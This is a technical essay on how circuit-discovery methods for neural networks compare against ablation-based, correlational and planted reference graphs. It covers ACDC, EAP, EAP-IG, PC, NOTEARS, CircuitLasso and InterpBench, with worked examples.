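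This matters for methods that keep only units that affect the output. Marks and colleagues found an SAE feature in layer 3 of Pythia-70M that helps the model continue numbered lists, but their graph showed nothing feeding into it. Mueller reran the analysis with that feature's activation as the target instead of the output. In the new graph, features for particular numbers fed into features for increasing sequences and lists of numbers, which in turn fed into the layer 3 feature. A reference graph that records each unit's effect on later units can include such intermediate steps even if they barely change the final answer.

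### Adding a signal as well as removing it

Path patching also misses the direct edge from A to C in the hiker network if we start with a boulder, because removing the boulder while holding B at 1 leaves C at 1. If we start without a boulder, path patching finds the edge, because setting A to 1 while holding B at 0 changes C from 1 to 0.

Mueller therefore recommends activating units that are off as well as ablating those that are on. Researchers can run an original prompt and insert a unit's value from an altered prompt, which is called noising. They can also run the altered prompt and restore the unit's original value, which is called denoising. Suppose a later unit computes max(M, N), and M and N are both 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one. Noising M has no effect on the later unit, because N is still 1, but denoising M raises it from 0 to 1. If the later unit computes min(M,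 N) instead, noising M lowers it from 1 to 0, and denoising M has no effect because N is still 0.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, prove this result for idealised logic gates. Noising recovers every input to an AND gate but not to an OR gate, denoising does the reverse, and both recover inputs that add. They propose running a discovery method both ways and combining the edges, which takes a fixed multiple of the computation for one search and avoids searching over all combinations. The two runs need comparable cutoffs, or the method will mistake some additive edges for inputs to gates. Neither run would find a backup that is completely inactive on both prompts.

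Noising and denoising can rank the same heads very differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings using Spearman's coefficient. In GPT-2 Small, the coefficient was 0.996 on a subject-verb agreement task where the two prompts differ by one word, and 0.919 on the Mary and John task when the altered prompt swaps the names. With three unrelated names instead, it was 0.509, and 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium. They show that the gap between the noising and denoising measures grows with the distance between the unit's two values and vanishes if the rest of the network responds linearly.

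Denoising can also fail. On the Mary and John task, it measured almost no effect from heads that detect repeated names, because those heads matter only when other heads are also working.

Mueller considers the objection that even a redundant cause should have some measurable effect, because network effects come in degrees. He replies that researchers apply a cutoff and drop the small effects. He also rejects the idea that a few missed edges are acceptable, since networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, which would make the gaps systematic. But he concedes that in 2024 nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up. Ye's result is the kind of evidence he lacked, but it comes from models trained on simple sequence tasks, and preemption is much better documented.

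### Replacement values and misranked circuits

The choice of zero, mean or resampling changes what an ablation does, sometimes in opposite directions on different prompts. Ahmad and colleagues' dose makes this easy to see. If m is the midpoint between a unit's values on a statement and its partner, and Δ is the partner's value minus the statement's own, setting the unit to v gives the dose

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

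Suppose a neuron is at 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false partner. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −4 on the true statement, which reverses the signal and goes far past the partner's value. On the false statement, the dose is +4, which exaggerates the neuron's normal signal. Setting it to the mean, 4, removes the difference in both cases. With resampling, the dose depends on the other prompt.

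Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the replacement value can lead researchers to choose the wrong circuit. They scored each candidate by circuit faithfulness, F, which they measured by replacing all signals outside the circuit and comparing the output distribution with the intact network's. They also measured each circuit's behaviour, Q, on separate prompts, as the share of its answers that matched the intact network's. For one task, Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 Small has to name a later year, Q was instead the share of answers that gave a later year.

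They compared only circuits of the same size, because a larger circuit naturally preserves more behaviour. A pair is misranked if the better circuit B and the worse circuit W satisfy

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues took published circuits for four language-model tasks, without using a discovery method, and replaced some of their components with an equal number of others. With resampling, F misranked 4.4 to 7.8 per cent of pairs of edited circuits, depending on the task. On Greater-Than, the rate was 4.4 per cent with resampling, 6.2 per cent with mean ablation and 53.4 per cent with zero ablation. In the Greater-Than pairs that zero ablation misranked, the circuit with the higher score gave 25.5 percentage points fewer correct answers on average. On the Mary and John task, mean ablation did worse than zero ablation, misranking 24.7 per cent of pairs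 compared with 19.5 per cent.

They then ran four discovery methods 30 times on each task. ACDC is the pruning algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, EAP and EAP-IG estimate edge effects from gradients, and Edge-SP learns which edges to keep. The table gives the percentage of misranked pairs among the circuits that each method found, across all four tasks.

| Method | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
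| EAP | 15.9 | 23.1 | 44.1 |
| EAP-IG | 24.4 | 46.2 | 37.6 |
| ACDC | 20.6 | 25.2 | 39.9 |
| Edge-SP | 13.2 | 18.8 | 42.9 |

The rates with resampling, 13.2 to 24.4 per cent, are higher than for the edited circuits, but the mistakes are smaller, with an average loss in Q of between 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points. With 100 test prompts and three replacement prompts for each, a single answer can change Q by a third of a point, so some of these reversals are probably noise.

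Geng and colleagues attribute misranking to context distortion. Components inside a circuit still receive input from outside it, and replacing that input makes them compute under conditions that would not normally occur. A circuit can then score well because it tolerates the replacement signals.

To test this, they chose 100 pairs of circuits that differed by at least half a point in Q and were misranked on two sets of prompts. They restored the intact network's signals on some of the connections outside both circuits and changed nothing else. In 96 of the 100 pairs, some restoration made F rank the better circuit higher on both sets of prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5 per cent of the groups of connections was enough.

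This is good evidence that the surrounding signals can decide the ranking. The figure of 96 is less impressive than it seems, because the search tried up to 50 random restorations per pair and needed only one to work. It would be more informative if compared with the rate at which the same search overturns correct rankings.

A bigger limitation is that Q is itself a resampling test. It replaces signals from outside the circuit with those from another prompt, so it does not measure behaviour in an undisturbed network. This gives F computed with resampling an advantage over F computed with zero, and part of the rise from 4.4 to 53.4 per cent reflects the difference between the two interventions. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can reproduce the right answers without being the mechanism. Their results show that the replacement value changes which circuit looks best, but they can't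 show which value is correct.

A graph built by ablating single units should have less context distortion, because only one unit has an artificial value in each run. But the example of the neuron at 5 and 3 shows that one such value can be enough to give a wrong result. A researcher can repeat the ablation with several replacement values, or with a range of doses, and see which edges remain. Each added value requires another set of runs.

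### Edges decided near a cutoff

The cutoff for counting an effect as an edge obviously makes a graph somewhat arbitrary. Graphs over TopK SAE features also depend on a less obvious cutoff, the one that determines which features are active. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li tests whether a graph can predict which features an ablation will push across this second cutoff.

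Suppose the SAE keeps the two highest scores, and three features score 1.00, 0.60 and 0.59. If an ablation lowers the second score by 0.02, to 0.58, the second feature's activation falls from 0.60 to 0 and the third's rises from 0 to 0.59. A change of 0.02 in one score has caused two large changes in activation, one of them in a feature whose score did not change.

Li defines a feature's margin as the distance between its score and the point where its selection would change. The usual attribution graph uses derivatives to predict how an ablation changes the features that are already active, so it misses features that enter or leave the top k. Li's margin graph instead applies the predicted changes to all the scores and then selects the top k again. For single-feature ablations between layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, where 0 is a perfect prediction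 and 1 is no better than predicting no change. In an SAE that keeps every positive score, activations don't jump when features turn on or off, and the usual graph had an error of only 0.075.

The measured ablation effects used as the standard here are exact, but what they show about the language model is less certain. Li inserted both graphs' predicted feature activations into Pythia-70M and checked how well they reproduced the ablation's effect on subject-verb agreement. The margin graph predicted the features better but reproduced this effect less accurately, with an average error of 0.285 logits against 0.146 for the other graph. Predicting no effect gave an error of 0.237. In the model itself, a change in the SAE's reconstruction error largely cancels the jump when one feature replaces another, but the insertion left that change out. Many strong edges between TopK features may therefore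 correspond to very little change in the network.

One way to reduce the problem is to compare features' scores before the SAE selects among them. Another is to scale a feature down slightly instead of setting it to zero. Scaling a feature to 90 per cent of its normal activation changed the selection in 19 to 25 per cent of cases, far less often than setting it to zero.

Cutoffs also make graphs unstable when units are redundant. With a pair like g₁ and g₂, an algorithm that removes unneeded edges one by one can drop either edge, after which the other becomes essential. Which edge remains depends on the order of removal or on a tiny difference between their measured effects. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on a copying task in five Pythia models, varying how common the words in the prompts were. The 75 resulting circuits differed in structure,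 even between repeated runs on words of similar frequency, but they worked about as well on words of other frequencies. In all but the smallest model, the edges common to most frequency groups recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Two ablation-based graphs can therefore have a large structural Hamming distance and still describe the same computation. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

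### What an ablation edge establishes

Ablation can still reject explanations that look convincing in observational data. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, grouped heads that tend to be active together and then ablated each group. In two models with about a billion parameters, this did more damage than ablating comparable random heads. In a third, OLMoE-1B-7B, the grouping was 3.05 standard deviations stronger than chance, but ablating the group improved the model's predictions. Xu concludes that the group is not a real circuit. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because removing heads whose function is to suppress an answer could also improve predictions. But the ablation rules out the claim that these heads, as a group, were helping the model on the tested inputs, which co-activation data alone could not do.

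An edge in an ablation graph supports only a limited claim. In Kendiukhov's map of Geneformer, an edge means that setting one SAE feature to zero consistently shifted another in the 20 cells tested. That remains true even if a different replacement value or other cells would give a different result, but it does not show that Geneformer normally relies on the connection. To call the graph "the mechanism", a researcher would need evidence that the edges persist under other reasonable interventions and that redundancy is not hiding other edges.

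## What each kind of discovery method estimates

Discovery methods estimate different quantities, so a method can estimate its quantity accurately and still disagree with a reference graph. The simplest method is pairwise correlation, but two units can correlate because they share a common cause, even if neither influences the other, as the worked example showed. Other methods hold additional units fixed, compare weights, or intervene.

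### The PC algorithm

The PC algorithm, named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, connects two variables only if no set of other variables accounts for their association. Mechanistic Validity's *A13 — Causal Discovery (NOTEARS / PC)*, part of an online guide to testing claims about circuits, outlines how researchers could apply it to attention heads and MLPs. The algorithm has four steps:

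1. Connect every pair of variables with an undirected edge.
2. For each pair, test whether the two variables are independent, first on their own and then with one, two or more others held fixed. If any test finds independence, remove the edge.
3. Find triples in which A and C are both connected to B but not to each other. If the set that made A and C independent did not include B, orient the edges as A → B ← C.
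4. Orient further edges wherever the opposite direction would create a cycle or another pattern like the one in step 3.

Suppose A drives both B and C, and B and C each also have their own random variation. B and C are correlated, but not among observations with the same value of A, so step 2 removes the edge between them, while a correlation graph would keep it.

PC gives the right answer under three assumptions. The first, causal sufficiency, is that no variable outside the graph influences two or more variables in it. The other two concern d-separation, a property of the graph alone. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is closed. Holding B fixed closes the paths A → B → C and A ← B → C, but opens the path A → B ← C, which is otherwise closed.

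The Markov assumption is that d-separated variables are independent. The faithfulness assumption is the converse, that variables are independent only if they are d-separated. PC needs faithfulness because it deletes an edge as soon as it finds an independence, whatever the reason for it.

### Markov equivalence and layer order

Even with unlimited data and all three assumptions, PC cannot always determine the direction of an arrow. The graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all imply that A and C are associated but become independent once B is fixed. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent, and PC's tests cannot distinguish them. The tests can distinguish A → B ← C from these three, because it implies that A and C are independent but become associated once B is fixed. PC therefore returns a partly directed graph, in which an edge has an arrowhead only if it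 has the same direction in all the equivalent graphs.

Two graphs are Markov equivalent exactly when they connect the same pairs of nodes and contain the same patterns A → B ← C with A and C unconnected. In a feedforward network, the order of the layers fixes the direction of every edge between layers, so two graphs that connect the same pairs across layers are identical. The researcher only has to find out which pairs are connected. Layer order cannot orient an edge that PC draws between two units in the same layer, but such an edge usually means that the units share inputs, since neither is an input to the other.

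### NOTEARS and DAGMA

The number of tests in PC grows very quickly with the number of variables. NOTEARS instead fits all the edges at once, by minimising

(1/2n)‖X − XW‖² + λ‖W‖₁, subject to h(W) = 0

X holds n observations of d variables, and Wᵢⱼ is the weight of the edge from i to j. The first term is the squared error when each variable is predicted from its parents, and the second, an L1 penalty, favours graphs with few edges. The function h is zero exactly when W has no cycles. Without that constraint, every variable could predict itself perfectly. DAGMA solves the same kind of problem with a different h. Navarro, Mateos and Rey (2026), in *Nonnegative DAG Learning via Concomitant Estimation*, give both:

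h_NOTEARS(W) = tr(exp(W∘W)) − d

h_DAGMA(W) = d log s − log det(sI − W∘W)

W∘W is W with each entry squared, so that positive and negative weights cannot cancel. The diagonal of its k-th power adds up the weights of all routes that return to their starting point in k steps. The matrix exponential combines these powers, so its trace exceeds d if the graph has a cycle. DAGMA's log-determinant combines them with different coefficients and is valid if the largest eigenvalue of W∘W is below s in absolute value. With two variables that each influence the other with weight 0.5, h is 0.063 for NOTEARS and, at the usual s = 1, 0.065 for DAGMA. If either weight is zero, h is zero for both methods.

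The fitted weights are direct effects if each variable is a linear sum of its parents plus independent noise. Navarro and colleagues point out that the least-squares term also assumes the noise has the same variance for every variable. Suppose that Y = X + N, where X and the noise N both have variance 1. The squared errors add up to 2 with the correct arrow, X → Y, and to 2.5 with the wrong one. Dividing Y by ten changes these totals to 1.01 and 0.52, so least squares gives the wrong arrow. Scaling both variables to unit variance makes the totals equal.

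Yin and colleagues cite work by Reisach and others showing that methods like NOTEARS can do well on synthetic benchmarks simply because variances tend to increase along the causal order. Neural activations have no natural common scale, so this is a serious problem for anyone who applies NOTEARS to them without fixing the edge directions first. Mechanistic Validity's *C09 — NOTEARS DAG Discovery* proposes applying NOTEARS to attention head activations, and warns that an edge may be only a predictive relationship through the residual stream.

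### Regression with a fixed layer order

When the order of the layers is known, the acyclicity constraint is unnecessary. CircuitLasso, the regression method of Yin and colleagues, sets every weight that would run backwards or within a block of units to zero and never changes it. What remains is a separate regression for each later unit j on the earlier units:

minimise ‖hⱼ − Σᵢ Aᵢⱼhᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ|Aᵢⱼ|

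This avoids the problem with variances because the regression has no arrows to reverse. On networks with planted circuits, it did about as well as gradient-based methods.

The coefficient Aᵢⱼ measures how much unit i adds to the best linear prediction of unit j when the other earlier units are held fixed. Apart from shrinkage by the penalty, it equals the direct effect if unit j is linear in its parents, all the parents are in the regression, and no combination of earlier units determines another. Yin and colleagues interpret a nonzero coefficient only as a dependency and advise against treating its size as an exact causal effect.

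They also argue that the penalty removes weak dependencies and keeps the strongest, but it can drop strong dependencies and keep weaker ones, as the worked example with seven units shows. In that example, e = b − a, where a = x₁ and b = x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the edges a→e and b→e had the two largest ablation effects. If we scale every unit to unit variance and minimise half the mean squared error plus the penalty, the regression drops a→e once λ exceeds 0.21 and b→e once it exceeds 0.45, but keeps a→c up to λ = 1. This happens because a and b are so similar that predicting the small difference between them takes two large coefficients.

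For SAE features, CircuitLasso runs a separate regression for each pair of layers. A regression of layer 7 on layer 3 does not hold the layers in between fixed, so an indirect influence can appear as an edge. Yin and colleagues, in their study of GPT-2 Small, averaged each feature over the tokens of a sentence, so an edge relates sentence-level averages rather than activations at particular positions. They had 32,768 features per layer and 8,551 sentences. With nearly four times as many predictors as observations, many sets of coefficients would fit equally well, and which one the method returns depends largely on the penalty.

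Some of the resulting edges seem to reflect patterns in the text. One connects a layer-11 feature for hunger and thirst to a layer-12 feature for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation and suggest that the two concepts often occur in the same sentence.

### Deterministic activations and shared inputs

Independent noise makes a variable differ between two observations even when its causes are the same. A neural network has no such noise, so two units vary separately only if some inputs make them.

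The worked example shows how much damage this can do. Its first layer also has two identical units, g₁ and g₂, and its second layer has c = a and f = max(g₁, g₂). Suppose that PC tests every pair with every possible set of other units held fixed, and that no test ever gives a wrong answer. It still deletes four of the five true edges:

- It deletes a→e at once, because a and e are independent through cancellation.
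- It deletes g₁→f when it holds g₂ fixed. That also fixes g₁, and a constant is independent of everything. It deletes g₂→f in the same way.
- It deletes a→c when it holds b and e fixed, because a = b − e.

Only b→e survives. The usual version of PC can keep other edges, depending on the order of the tests, because it holds fixed only units still connected to one of the two being tested. Layer order helps a little, since PC also keeps a→c if it never holds a layer-2 unit fixed while testing edges into layer 2.

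| | Correlation above 0.5 | PC, all sets | Regression, small penalty | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a→c | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| a→e | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| b→e | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| g₁→f and g₂→f | Both | Neither | One or both | Neither |
| False edges | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Regression does best in this example because all the parents are in the graph and the relationships that matter are linear in them. By fitting a and b together, it recovers a→e, which correlation and PC miss. But it cannot determine how much of f comes from g₁ and how much from g₂. Any split with the same total fits equally well and has the same penalty, so the split it returns depends on the numerical solver.

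The shared input is also a common cause that most graphs omit. Omitting it doesn't distort the edges into layer 2 as long as the graph includes every layer-1 unit, since the input reaches layer 2 only through those units. But if we omit the unit a, regression predicts c from b, g₁ and g₂ and produces false edges. Graphs of language models always omit something. Yin and colleagues cite the residual stream and the SAE's reconstruction error as reasons why causal sufficiency holds only approximately.

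### How often faithfulness fails in synthetic data

Exact cancellation is rare if the weights are random, but near cancellation is common, and with limited data the two look the same. Statisticians therefore use a stricter condition, λ-strong faithfulness, which sets a minimum size λ for the correlation of every pair that should be dependent. (This λ is unrelated to the penalty above.)

*Since Faithfulness Fails* estimated how often randomly generated nonlinear systems meet this condition. Even in small, sparse graphs, with six variables and an average of one neighbour each, only about half of the systems met it at λ = 0.03 and about 20 per cent at λ = 0.1. For linear systems, the paper cites a proof by Uhler and colleagues that the share falls exponentially as graphs become larger and denser.

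To see how this affects discovery, the researchers generated 90 datasets from five-variable graphs. They scored every possible graph with neural networks of the same form as those that produced the data, which removes most other sources of error. They recovered 26 of the 90 graphs up to Markov equivalence with 250 observations, 34 with 2,500, and only 35 with 8,000. The estimated λ was around 0.2 for datasets that needed 20 observations for recovery, and always below 0.05 for those that needed 8,000.

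Weak correlations are less of a problem in a language model than in these experiments, because we can run the model on millions of tokens. The synthetic systems were much easier in other respects, with independent noise, no missing variables and five or six nodes. More tokens would not help recover an edge like a→e, whose correlation is exactly zero, or distinguish two units whose values are always equal.

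### Relations between features at different tokens

One way to obtain something like independent noise is to follow features along a text, since each new token brings information that the earlier tokens did not determine. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, model the activations xₜ of one layer at token t as a linear function of hidden features zₜ, which follow

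zₜ = Σ B_τ zₜ₋τ + M zₜ + εₜ

The matrices B_τ hold the time-delayed relations from features τ tokens earlier. M holds the instantaneous relations between features at the same token and has no cycles. The noise εₜ is independent across features and tokens. The training objective sums the reconstruction error, the absolute size of the estimated noise, and an L1 penalty on B and M.

Under certain conditions, the data determine the features, up to their order and scale, and the graph that connects them. In other words, the model is identifiable. The main conditions are:

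- The features have a smooth joint density that is positive everywhere. This rules out exact copies like g₁ and g₂.
- Earlier features change the distribution of later ones in enough different ways.
- The relations are sparse. No feature has a neighbour that is also connected to all of its other neighbours.
- Two features connected at the same token do not have identical causes at earlier tokens.

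Under the method's assumptions, the right model is the one with the fewest edges among those that fit the data equally well. On synthetic data that followed the model, the method recovered the features with an average correlation of about 0.9 at up to 1,024 dimensions. An earlier method with similar guarantees ran out of memory above 200 dimensions.

Song and colleagues then trained the model on 50 million tokens of activations from Pythia-160M. Their model connected nationality adjectives to the nouns that tend to follow them, with a coefficient of 0.81, and in legal texts it connected "appeals" to a later "affirmed". In a test on legal text, the strongest pair's coefficient was 19.95 times the standard deviation of all coefficients, compared with 0.54 times for a regression on ordinary SAE features. The L1 penalty shrinks most coefficients, which lowers the standard deviation, so sparsity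 probably accounts for part of that difference. The published examples also come from a model with 3,072 features for 768 activations, but the theory requires equal numbers of each.

The larger problem is that such an edge can correctly describe legal prose and still be false by the ablation reference. In a transformer, a layer's activations at one token depend on earlier layers, but not on the same layer's activations at earlier tokens, so ablating the "appeals" feature while the model reads a fixed text could not change the "affirmed" feature in the same layer. Song (2026), in *Understanding Language Models 2*, recommends first checking that retraining gives the same features, then estimating the relations between them, and finally testing those relations by intervention.

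### Comparing feature directions

Laptev and colleagues take the direction f of an SAE feature after a layer, compare it with every feature direction vₖ at an earlier point, and keep the best match:

s = maxₖ (f · vₖ)

Laptev and colleagues compute s, the cosine similarity between feature directions of length 1, for the residual stream before the layer, the attention output and the MLP output. A high s for the earlier residual stream alone suggests that the layer passed the feature on unchanged, and a high s for the MLP output alone suggests that the MLP created it. The comparison requires SAEs that describe the same vector space. The published attention SAEs for Gemma 2 2B did not, so Laptev and colleagues trained new ones.

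Cosine similarity has a causal reading because the residual stream is a running sum. As in the test by Droste and colleagues, an earlier feature with activation z and direction v directly contributes z(w · v) to the score of a later feature with encoder weights w. The cosine between v and the later feature's direction f is a good substitute for w · v if w and f point roughly the same way, which they often but not always do. For example, if f = (1, 0) and w = (1, −1), an earlier feature with direction (0, 1) has a cosine of zero with f but lowers the later feature's score by z. The method also keeps only the highest cosine, so it does not search for suppression.

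The cosine also cannot detect anything that attention or an MLP computes from the earlier feature, because only the direct route through the sum preserves directions. The graph is the same for every prompt because the weights are the same.

To test the matches, Laptev and colleagues removed the matched earlier feature at single tokens and checked whether the later feature switched off. The best match worked better than a random choice from the five best. This comparison is demanding in one sense, because all five resemble the later feature, but it leaves out earlier features that have low cosine similarity to the later feature and still affect it.

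### Pruning edges with ACDC

ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, tests edges by intervention. It starts with all the edges in the network and works backwards from the output:

1. Take the next component v, beginning with the output, and go through the edges that enter it.
2. For an edge from w to v, replace the signal that w sends to v with its value on an altered prompt. Edges that ACDC removed earlier keep their replacement values as well.
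3. Measure how far the output distribution now is from that of the intact network.
4. If this distance has grown by less than a cutoff τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. If G is the intact network and H the current subgraph, ACDC removes an edge when

D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) < τ

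ACDC therefore estimates the edge's extra effect on the output, given everything it has already removed. Because the experimenter sets the signal, common causes cannot produce a false edge, and ACDC does not need to assume independent noise or statistical faithfulness. Like other ablation methods, it can still miss an influence if another path compensates for it.

ACDC also removes the edge from w to v if w strongly changes v but v barely affects the output on these prompts. This removal is correct by ACDC's own criterion, but it would count as a miss against an ablation reference that records the response of v.

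The output measure also affects which heads ACDC keeps. If a researcher uses the model's preference for the correct answer instead of the KL divergence, removing a head that lowers this preference improves the score, so ACDC discards the head. On the task with Mary and John, Conmy and colleagues could not use that measure to recover the heads that suppress the correct name. With KL divergence, they recovered these heads only at very low cutoffs, which also kept many more edges.

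### Gradient estimates of an intervention

ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced, applies attribution patching to edges, so it estimates all their effects at once. For an edge from u to v, the estimated change in a measure L of the output is

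ΔL ≈ (z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ ∇ᵥL

Here zᵤ and z′ᵤ are the outputs of u on the original and the altered prompt, and ∇ᵥL is the gradient of L with respect to the input of v on the original prompt. The estimate is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion. Researchers rank the edges by its absolute value and keep the highest-ranked ones.

The estimate is exact if L changes linearly as the signal moves from zᵤ to z′ᵤ, and otherwise it can be far off. Syed and colleagues compared the estimates with the effects of real interventions in a small model that completes descriptions of Python functions. The estimates explained 27 per cent of the variance in the measured effects and were, on average, too large by a factor of about two.

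With KL divergence as L, EAP gives every edge a score of zero, because the divergence is at its minimum on the original prompt and its gradient there is zero. Saturation causes a similar failure in individual edges, because a unit that is fully on hardly responds to small changes, even if a large change would switch it off. *AtP* (2024) finds this in attention, where the weights can be so close to 0 or 1 that their gradients nearly vanish. It also describes edges where large positive and negative effects cancel. The estimate is then a small difference between two large numbers, and an error in either can hide a real effect.

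Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address zero gradients by averaging the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Their method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), uses

ΔL ≈ (z′ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ (1/m) Σₖ ∇ᵥL(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))

where x and x′ are the embeddings of the original and altered prompts, k runs from 1 to m, and m = 5 is usually enough. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model, so it is possible to blend two prompts in this form.

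Two small networks illustrate the effect of the averaging. In both, each unit A copies an input that is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, B is the output, and σ is the logistic function. The table gives the change in B when a single A changes from 1 to 0.

| Network | Measured effect | EAP | EAP-IG, m = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cause: B = σ(8A − 4) | −0.964 | −0.141 | −0.957 |
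| Two redundant causes: B = σ(8A₁ + 8A₂ − 4) | −0.018 | −0.00005 | −0.470 |

With one cause, EAP uses only the flat part of the curve and estimates a seventh of the true effect, while EAP-IG is almost exactly right. With two redundant causes, EAP-IG gives each one a score 26 times the effect of ablating it alone. Each score is roughly half of 0.982, the amount B falls when both causes are removed, because both units change together as the prompts blend. The scores therefore reflect the redundancy that single ablation misses. A reference built from single ablations would count both edges as errors, while one built from joint ablations would count them as correct.

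On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, the circuits that Hanna and colleagues found with EAP-IG preserved the model's behaviour at least as well as those from EAP. Circuits chosen by measuring each edge's effect directly were sometimes better than both. Hanna and colleagues tested each circuit by replacing everything outside it at once, which does not measure how accurately either method estimates a single edge's effect.

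Other remedies keep the fast estimate and check it where it is most likely to be wrong. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) scores the reliability of each attention head's estimate and adds a second-order correction to those that may be unreliable. In the network with one cause, the second-order term of the Taylor expansion would change the estimate from −0.141 to −0.686, still well short of −0.964. *AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses gradients for the rest of the calculation. It then intervenes on random groups of low-scoring components to estimate the effects missing from the gradient estimates.

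## Networks with planted mechanisms as a third reference

When a discovery method's graph differs from an ablation graph or a correlation graph, the reference graph may be wrong. To avoid this, researchers can choose the graph first and then make a network that follows it. InterpBench is the largest collection of such networks in this literature, but it uses interventions to plant the mechanisms, so it is not a neutral test of ablation against correlation.

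### From a program to a network

The most direct way to plant a mechanism is to write the weights. The compiler Tracr does this for programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. The compiled network does exactly what the program specifies, but unlike in a trained network, most of its weights and activations are zero.

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses compiled networks as blueprints for training more realistic ones. Of its 86 transformers, 85 follow RASP programs for tasks such as removing repeated tokens or spotting spam keywords. The last follows a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit for sentences about Mary and John.

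For the RASP programs, they assign each attention head or MLP in the blueprint to a unit of the same kind in the same layer of the new network. The new network has up to four heads per layer, so some units are spare. Training minimises three losses. In the formulas, b and s are two inputs, P is the program, N is the network, V is a step of the program, V′ is the unit assigned to it, and U is a spare unit.

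- The behaviour loss compares the undisturbed network's output with the correct one: Loss(y(b), N(b)).
- The intervention loss swaps in a value from input s, in both the program and the network, and compares the outputs: Loss(P(b | do(V = V(s))), N(b | do(V′ = V′(s)))).
- The strictness loss does the same swap in a spare unit and penalises any departure from the correct output: Loss(y(b), N(b | do(U = U(s)))).

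An earlier method used only the first two losses, but an example adapted from Gupta and colleagues shows that these are not enough. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, with 3x as its only intermediate step. The network has an assigned unit a = 3x and two spare units, p = x and q = −x, and its output is a + p + q + 2. For x = 1, the program and the network both output 5. If we replace 3x in the program and a in the network with their value for x = 4, both output 14. The first two losses are therefore zero, although p and q both affect the network's output. Replacing p with its value for x = 4 changes the output from 5 to 8, which the strictness loss penalises.

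Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main RASP networks until they passed every intervention check, of both kinds, on a validation set.

### What the training guarantees

These checks all use resampling, so a reference graph built by resample ablation should agree with the planted one almost by design. Gupta and colleagues also tried mean and zero ablation on the finished networks. The table gives the percentage of outputs that changed for two of the programs, one that subtracts the share of closing tokens from the share of opening tokens and one that detects spam.

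| Program and units | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening minus closing: planted units, median | 86 | 67 | 93 |
| Opening minus closing: spare units, highest | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Spam: planted units, median | 100 | 22 | 0 |
| Spam: spare units, highest | 0 | 0 | 10 |

For the spam program, zero ablation gets the circuit backwards, since ablating the planted units has no effect and ablating a spare unit has some. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, or that zero ablation may be unreliable. The strictness loss allows a spare unit to contribute a constant, which zero ablation would remove. Zero ablation would therefore include such a unit in the graph, while resampling would leave it out, as the planted graph does.

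Training for the 16 main networks also swapped only one spare unit at a time, so spare units could still affect the output together. When Gupta and colleagues set all the spare units to their means at once, accuracy on the 14 classification programs ranged from 63 to 100 per cent. One of the other two programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". None of the network's answers for it stayed within 0.05 of the correct fraction, and only 84 per cent stayed within 0.25. For 69 networks added later, training swapped a random half of the spare units together, to make them less likely to act as backups.

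All three losses compare final outputs, so the planted graph covers only influence that reaches the output. A spare unit could respond strongly to a planted one without penalty if nothing downstream used the response. An ablation reference that records how every unit responds would include an edge from the planted unit to the spare one, but that edge would be false under the planted reference. The two units would probably also correlate, so a correlation graph would include the edge too.

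### A regression on planted circuits

Yin and colleagues compared CircuitLasso, their layer-ordered regression, with the gradient methods EAP and EAP-IG on the 16 main networks and the task with Mary and John, running each method three times. Over the 17 tasks, CircuitLasso's mean structural Hamming distance from the true graph was 3.16, compared with 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP. CircuitLasso took an average of 16.3 seconds per task, while EAP-IG took 49.1 and EAP took 33.7. A nonlinear version of CircuitLasso had a mean distance of 2.84 but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one.

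This is a good result for a method that never intervenes, but CircuitLasso had some help. The researchers gave it the order of the layers. This was no advantage over EAP and EAP-IG, which also score only forward edges, but it means the experiment did not test whether observational data can reveal an edge's direction. CircuitLasso also received the altered prompts that the gradient methods use for their comparisons, so its recordings included contrasts designed to bring out the task.

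Yin and colleagues claim that the methods are comparable in accuracy, not that they are statistically equivalent. CircuitLasso and EAP-IG had identical SHDs on 11 of the 16 networks and differed by at most one on the other five. This agreement is less impressive given that nine of the true graphs have only two edges. In all nine, EAP-IG found one of the two edges and added no false ones. CircuitLasso did the same in seven and returned no edges in the other two.

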